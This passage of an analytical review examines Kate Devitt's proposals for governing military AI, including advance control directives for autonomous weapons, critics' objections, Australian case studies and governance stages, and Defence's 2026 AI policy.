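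Her solution is the advance control directive, a document in which a commander authorises and limits what a system may do while nobody can intervene. She models it on medical advance care directives, which date from the 1970s and let patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. These carry more legal weight when the patient has had repeated, detailed conversations with doctors. Devitt argues that a commander who signs on the basis of partial or misleading information has likewise not made an autonomous decision, and that commanders need advice from lawyers, engineers and operational experts while there is time to think.

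The commander also needs to rehearse in simulation at a speed that people can follow. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence system so that she could consider each decision, and speed up a long patrol so that she experienced it as a series of events. Devitt calls this work "autonomy command" and thinks it requires an unusual officer, who needs less courage in the face of danger and more patience for detail and hypothetical scenarios.

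Devitt mentions long-range undersea surveillance as a slow operation but does not write a directive for it. The table lists the nine things she suggests a directive should contain, with invented entries for an unarmed vehicle on a 60-day patrol.

| Suggested content | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Description of the capability | Battery-powered; 3 knots; listens for ships and submarines; can use satellites only at the surface |
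| 2. Operational context | Deep open ocean; unreliable in noisy shipping lanes |
| 3. Authorised missions and parameters | Record vessels inside a marked area; do not follow them out of it |
| 4. Governance and legal obligations | Stay 15 nautical miles from foreign coasts, whose territorial waters extend 12; avoid protected reefs |
| 5. Commander's goals, risk preferences and values | Lose the vehicle rather than enter foreign waters; do not surface near ships |
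| 6. Lines of responsibility | Manufacturer: navigation software. Commander: area, route and rules |
| 7. Safety procedures | Keep one kilometre from other vessels |
| 8. Damage and retrieval | If steering fails, surface, send position and wait for recovery |
| 9. Records | Log position, contacts, faults and every rule applied |

At 200 times normal speed, a simulated rehearsal of the whole patrol would take about seven hours. It might reveal a conflict between the fourth and fifth entries. Suppose the vehicle's position estimate drifts by one nautical mile for every 200 it travels underwater. After 600 miles, or a little over eight days, the error would equal the three-mile margin outside foreign waters, so the vehicle must surface before then to correct it. But the fifth entry forbids surfacing if a fishing fleet is overhead. After seeing this conflict, the commander could add an instruction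 to head out to sea and surface there.

Other gaps are harder to foresee. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it finds a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard but would reveal its position by helping. The sample directive has no rule for this, and none of her nine headings clearly requires one. The headings also don't include an expiry date for the authorisation or a default action for when no rule fits. A surveillance vehicle could surface and request instructions, but a weapon might not be able to.

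### Objections to advance control

Devitt concedes that there is "a wealth of evidence" that advance care directives in medicine do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover them. She replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what the commander authorised. Restricting the functions is sensible, but strict adherence to the authorisation may make matters worse, since a doctor can notice that a directive no longer fits the patient's situation, whereas a machine may keep following its instructions. The proposal therefore looks strongest in simple surroundings, such as the deep ocean, and weakest in a town where civilians and fighters mix.

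She also considers the objection that patients risk their own lives while commanders do not. She replies that commanders take risks too, because they may face legal consequences or suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having violated one's own values. A deeper difference is that the people near a weapon's target haven't consented to what may happen to them, as a patient has. The comparison can therefore show how to make a careful decision in advance, but not that the commander has the right to make it.

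Peter Asaro, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, holds that whoever verifies targets and initiates lethal force must have enough time to deliberate. Devitt answers that the deliberation can happen beforehand, during planning and simulation. Advance deliberation can settle which kinds of target are legitimate. But if Asaro means that a person must consider each particular target, no amount of preparation can meet his requirement, because the commander doesn't yet know who or what the weapon will find.

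The International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons, timely intervention, and a ban on those that select people as targets. Devitt points out that armed forces have used software to control weapons for over forty years. She thinks command can secure accountability without constant direct control, and cites legal scholars who argue that a distant device remains under command if an identifiable person directs it and answers for its behaviour. She admits that it is an open question whether such systems can be predictable enough. Her directives are meant for periods when nobody can intervene, so they replace the Red Cross's requirement for supervision and timely intervention rather than meet it.

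Devitt finds the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" ambiguous and doesn't try to settle what the phrase means. She suggests approaching it through command and responsibility, so that people count as in control when they are morally and legally responsible for what they decide with an AI. But this may reverse the right order, in which people are held responsible because they have control. A commander can accept legal responsibility for a weapon by signing a form, but signing gives her no more influence over it.

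The person who signs the document could herself become a cooked apple. Many specialists would have prepared it, she would be relying on simulations she did not build, and she would be the obvious person to blame. The sixth heading, on lines of responsibility, gives her some protection. Devitt considers making a whole team responsible but prefers to tie acts of war to specific people, so that other countries can judge whether those acts were legitimate.

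### The wider debate since 2025

Scholars have continued to argue about whether people can control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand. The two philosophers discussed next address this general question without citing Devitt, but their arguments bear on her proposal.

Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit "out-of-the-loop" weapons, which no one can override after activation. He argues that machines cannot recognise moral reasons and can only follow physical stand-ins for them, such as the colour of a uniform. He would allow some "on-the-loop" weapons, which fire by themselves unless a person stops them. He also offers an alternative to Devitt's single commander, in which the analyst who identifies a target, the operator who fires and the commander who gives the order are each responsible for the killing, jointly with the others.

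Miller's ban would rule out advance control directives for weapons that are out of contact. But one of the on-the-loop cases he might permit is close to what he would ban. In that case, a single attacker threatens massive civilian deaths, and an operator could physically override the defence but has no time to make an informed judgment, so the override adds little. Miller places responsibility on the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon, much as Devitt would.

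In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through limits set in advance, even if nobody can recall it. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could send it only where there is no construction work, or only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Wood says that such a weapon extends its user's will, whereas people who follow AI advice without thinking hand their will over to it. The warning about AI advice also applies to Devitt's work, because she expects AI to help commanders plan, and a commander who simply accepted an AI's draft directive would have done little deliberating herself.

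If a farmer does go out at night and the weapon kills him, Wood would still say that its users controlled it, as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling every fragment. That is a fair use of the word, but it makes control a weaker safeguard than many critics want. Wood notes that the United Nations expert group on these weapons has moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". The group's draft text of May 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is broad enough to fit either view.

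The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better procedures can settle the matter. In *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025), she argued that ethics was disappearing from warfare conducted at machine speed. She developed the point in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026. She writes that efforts to turn "responsible AI" into design requirements are important, but that they centre on legal compliance, and what is lawful may still be wrong. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must regard everyone it affects as human beings, not as data.

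She criticises military AI policy in general, but her criticism also applies to Devitt's nine headings, none of which mentions the people a system might harm. Devitt could add a heading that required the commander to describe those people and explain why the mission justified the danger to them, though its value would depend on how carefully the commander thought about the answer. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes following rules from exercising judgment, and traceability from accountability. A commander could complete every part of a directive and keep perfect records without seriously considering whether the mission should go ahead.

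## How the method was used and received, 2021 to 2026

Devitt co-wrote two case studies of the Canberra method in use. One concerned a commercial targeting aid, and the other an imagined command system.

### Athena AI

Athena AI is a targeting aid from a Brisbane company of the same name. It alerts the operator when it detects people or objects that a force may not attack, such as civilians, injured people, surrendering fighters and buildings with protected symbols. Moving targets are especially difficult. Anyone striking a vehicle in a town must consider where the weapon will land, what it will do to the vehicle, and who and what is nearby, and the answers change as the vehicle moves. The software shows the probability of blast damage and its confidence in each classification, and the operator makes the decision.

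Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems*, describe how the project dealt with ethics. It began in 2018 with the idea of "minimally just" AI that Scholz and Galliott had proposed, and went through four steps:

1. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios in which people had to make hard decisions with little intelligence.
2. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors experts worked out how software could support the law and the rules of engagement. They produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months.
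3. Engineers and military staff filled in the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute. It led them to ask where their data came from, whether it was biased, and what would happen if the system mislabelled something.
4. The team entered the risks in a matrix and went back to it at every milestone.

Most of this happened before the Canberra report existed, and some of the project's working methods became tools in that report. The case study therefore shows where the tools came from, but it is a poor test of whether they suit other projects.

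The team changed how it trained the AI to reduce ethical risks. It can also trace each neural network back to its training data and its results on footage not used in training. But Roberson and colleagues do not list the risks in the matrix or say which ones the team resolved, so it is hard to tell what the matrix contributed. The project had made "improved ethical decision making" a core measure of performance from the start, yet the paper gives no result for it. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups of operators the same scenarios, one group with the software and one without, and counting how often each chose an unlawful strike.

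The assessment was not independent. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and four of the other authors, including Devitt and Scholz, worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, which had helped the company design the system's legal and ethical support. They report that the project created a "genuine ethics-focused culture" and that its reputation brought the company more business. They also say that DSTG's human-factors researchers were evaluating the product independently, and those results would be better evidence than the team's own account.

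### An imagined command system

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) describe their work as the first formal application of the method. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, applied the method alone in about eight weeks, finishing two days before Defence released the Canberra report in February 2021.

Gaetjens started with Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. The operator chooses a task, called a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. In a 2018 exercise, one operator managed 17 vehicles, which would usually take about 68 people, or four per vehicle. The developers never meant to deploy Allied IMPACT, so Gaetjens assessed a future version that would also monitor the operator's voice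 and eyes, and take over tasks when the operator seemed overloaded.

She used an adapted version of the checklist, but not the risk matrix or the LEAPP. She read documents, interviewed experts and watched a demonstration, then examined the system under each of the 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios in which something goes wrong.

In one scenario, two operators do the same training exercise. The first is tired, so the software starts allocating vehicles itself and shortens the notifications on the screen. When an urgent task arrives, the operator has already assigned the best vehicle for it to a minor job. The software is not allowed to reassign a vehicle that a human has tasked, so it sends a worse one. This happens repeatedly, and several missions fail. The second operator is alert, approves every allocation personally and does much better. Each of the software's rules seems sensible alone,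 but together they leave the first operator with less knowledge and control when both matter most. At least two of Devitt's three conditions of responsibility, knowledge and capability, are in doubt, so it would be hard to blame this operator fairly.

Other scenarios involve different failures:

- Software finds toys in a building and concludes that children are probably inside. The commander orders tear gas instead of lethal force, and the occupants turn out to be enemy fighters, who attack.
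- A module that enforces flight policies rejects a short cut through civilian airspace, although air traffic control has raised no objection. The operator can't find out why, and the drone arrives too late.
- An eye tracker mistakes an involuntary eye movement for inattention, and the operator loses a promotion.

The study also found a fault in Allied IMPACT. Operators had no way to acknowledge a message, so an investigator reading the logs could not tell whether an operator had seen a warning. A designer could fix this fairly easily, and the fix would matter a great deal if someone were held responsible for a death.

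Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence write policies on accountability, training, and data for AI. In their summary they call the lack of such policies "critical policy gaps", but they also say they did not have time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly. Their suggestions for the method included a glossary, a guidebook with worked examples, new topics on data and on people's ability to challenge a decision, and a quick rating of each topic so that teams could concentrate on the most serious risks.

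The study did not change a real system, because nobody was building the hypothetical system it described, and nobody tested the scenarios. Devitt and Shanahan were also among the six experts Gaetjens interviewed, and they had been researching the same kind of operator monitoring. The report was still critical, but their involvement leaves open whether a team without access to the method's lead author could use the checklist as effectively.

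### Australia's system of control

The method was a small part of how Australia governed military technology. In 2019 Australia described its wider system to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, a chapter they drafted in November 2021, list its nine stages:

1. Legal and policy framework
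2. Design and development
3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

The Canberra tools belong mainly to the second and third stages, and an advance control directive would fit the sixth. Australia used this system of stages to argue that existing law is enough and that a ban on autonomous weapons would be premature. The stages show that people can influence a weapon long before anyone fires it. But the system is open to the same objection as advance control directives, because everyone involved could do their work properly without considering the particular person the weapon eventually strikes.

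Devitt and Copeland argue that a thorough Article 36 review must ensure that operators understand what the weapon does, where it fails and what is likely to happen when they use it. Roberson and colleagues observe in the Athena AI paper that reviews usually come late in procurement, and propose starting them during design.

Devitt and Copeland found no ethics framework specifically for AI in Defence and no formal Defence AI strategy. Defence had promised guidelines on the ethical use of data, but planned to base them on two research codes that give no guidance on developing military AI. The Navy, Army and Air Force had each published general commitments to ethics and law, and Defence had doctrine on military ethics and leadership, but these covered how people should behave, not how to assess software.

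One of the chapter's main findings is that existing international law can govern AI weapons as effectively as other weapons. The chapter's evidence does not fully support this finding. According to a footnote, there is sometimes "considerable uncertainty" about how to apply the law when AI has played a large part in a decision. The chapter also quotes a 2015 Senate committee that was not convinced existing law was sufficient and wanted Australia to support international regulation.

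Devitt and Copeland report that Australia was testing the method in an allied research programme on AI. They quote Zoe Stanley-Lockman, an editor of the book they were writing for, who called it "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies". She particularly liked the LEAPP, because a contractor that ignored a risk could face delays later or lose the sale.

### A network to protect civilians

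*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) also proposes a communications network, called PAUSE, to get information to the people who use weapons. PAUSE would use Whiteflag, a messaging protocol that Timo Schless, one of the paper's four authors, helped to develop.

The proposal responds to human error. An analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm found that most were mistakes, though some followed from deliberate decisions to accept the harm. People missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for fighters. Hospitals can be hard to recognise because some operate in tents, and a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to see a red cross.

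Aid organisations, journalists, governments, armed forces and the public would report on protected people, buildings and infrastructure. The network would record the reports on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, and senders would build reputations. AI would compare the reports with other sources and warn people planning or carrying out attacks. If a hospital moved into tents after a bombardment, its staff could send the new location, the AI could check it against drone images, and an aircrew could receive a warning before firing.

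Comparing sources helps only if they are independent, like the two witnesses in the example from Devitt's thesis. If a second report just repeats the first, as often happens on social media, it should not increase confidence in the claim.

The network would also have to get warnings in time to someone who could stop an attack. The Kunduz hospital was already on a no-strike list when American forces attacked it at short notice to defend troops on the ground, so another record of its position would have made no difference by itself.

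People could also abuse the network. Fighters could register an ammunition store as a clinic, and the ledger would preserve the false report. The record might help investigators later, but a commander could not rely on it to know what was in the building. Accurate locations could be even more dangerous. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities deliberately, and they acknowledge that awareness achieves little without humanitarian intent. Such attackers could use the network to find a hospital that had moved, so it would need to control who can see which locations.

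The paper describes itself as a first step, with design work and trials still to come. Its real-world example is a similar system that the US aid agency USAID was developing.

### Outside criticism

In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) compared the Australian method with two sets of American guidance. They knew of no others from defence organisations that explained how to put AI ethics principles into practice. They welcomed such efforts in general, but argued that the Australian method does not explain how to derive ethical requirements from the five facets, does not specify the wider governance process that would ensure its integrity and repeatability, and gives accountable decision-makers less specific guidance than they need.

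They treat the facets as principles, although the Canberra report declined to offer principles. That does not answer the first criticism, because a team still has to turn a question such as "How is AI controlled?" into a requirement it can test. In the imagined emblem detector example, the checklist gave no way to decide how many missed emblems were too many.

The criticism about repeatability conflicts with Gaetjens and colleagues' praise for the method's flexibility. They encouraged users to select the parts most relevant to their project, but two teams that select different parts may reach different conclusions about the same system, and a contractor could leave out the topics most likely to cause it trouble. Defence could find out how serious this is by having two teams assess the same system and comparing the risks they list.

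Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that guidance written for one kind of system is harder to reuse for others. They also leave each organisation to settle details such as whom to consult and how to audit a system. Their criticism is therefore compatible with Stanley-Lockman's praise. The method could be more concrete than what other allies had produced in 2021 and still not give engineers a way to judge when a weapon is good enough.

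*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) makes a political criticism of how American, British and Australian defence documents use the words "trust" and "ethics". It draws on Maja Zehfuss's argument that ethical language has helped to legitimise war. The article describes the method's facets, two-part model of trust and three tools, but does not assess how well the tools work. It uses the report as an example of a wider tendency among armed forces to concentrate on making technology trustworthy and neglect the question of whom they will use it against and why.

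The article also cites a 2023 interview Devitt gave Tongol, in which she said that "no one wants to be the baddies" and that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie". The article treats her remarks as part of a story in which Australia is ethical and its adversaries are not.

The point about neglected questions is fair. In the humanitarian paper, Devitt and her co-authors openly treat the arrival of new military technology as a given, and the five facet questions rest on much the same assumption. One could reply that project managers do not decide whether a country goes to war, and that a design method need not settle that question for them. That reply is reasonable as long as nobody presents a completed checklist as evidence that a particular use of force is justified. The article acknowledges that it has not shown how the language of trust affects military practice or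 policy.

### Defence policy in 2026

The Australian government's first policy on its own use of AI, issued in 2024, exempted the defence portfolio (InnovationAus, *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*). In March 2026, Cyber Daily reported in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) that the Australian Department of Defence had released its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The policy applies to every stage of the technology's life.

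The Australian Department of Defence says on its web page about the policy, *Artificial intelligence*, that it will follow Australian and international law and take a risk-based approach. It also promises to preserve "individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes". These commitments overlap with the method's facets of law and responsibility, but they are common in military AI policies and do not show that the method influenced this one. A project team could still use the risk matrix and a LEAPP to help meet them.

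Five years earlier, Gaetjens and colleagues had asked Defence how much an operator or commander must know about an AI recommendation before it is fair to hold that person accountable for acting on it. They considered spreading responsibility across everyone who contributed to a decision, including designers, or treating the operator as the commander of the software. The second option is closer to Devitt's preference for tying acts of war to specific people. But an operator who takes on a commander's responsibility needs suitable training, enough seniority and a real chance to refuse the software's recommendations. Without these, the policy could produce more of the people Devitt calls "cooked apples".

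Defence officials and scholars were still discussing the issue later in the policy's first year. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) introduced a podcast in which Defence's chief data officer and an AI strategist explained how commanders would remain accountable as autonomy changed decision-making. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, the editors asked whether human operators could realistically remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". Devitt's interview with Tongol predates the policy by three years, so it cannot show whether she thinks the policy resolves that question.
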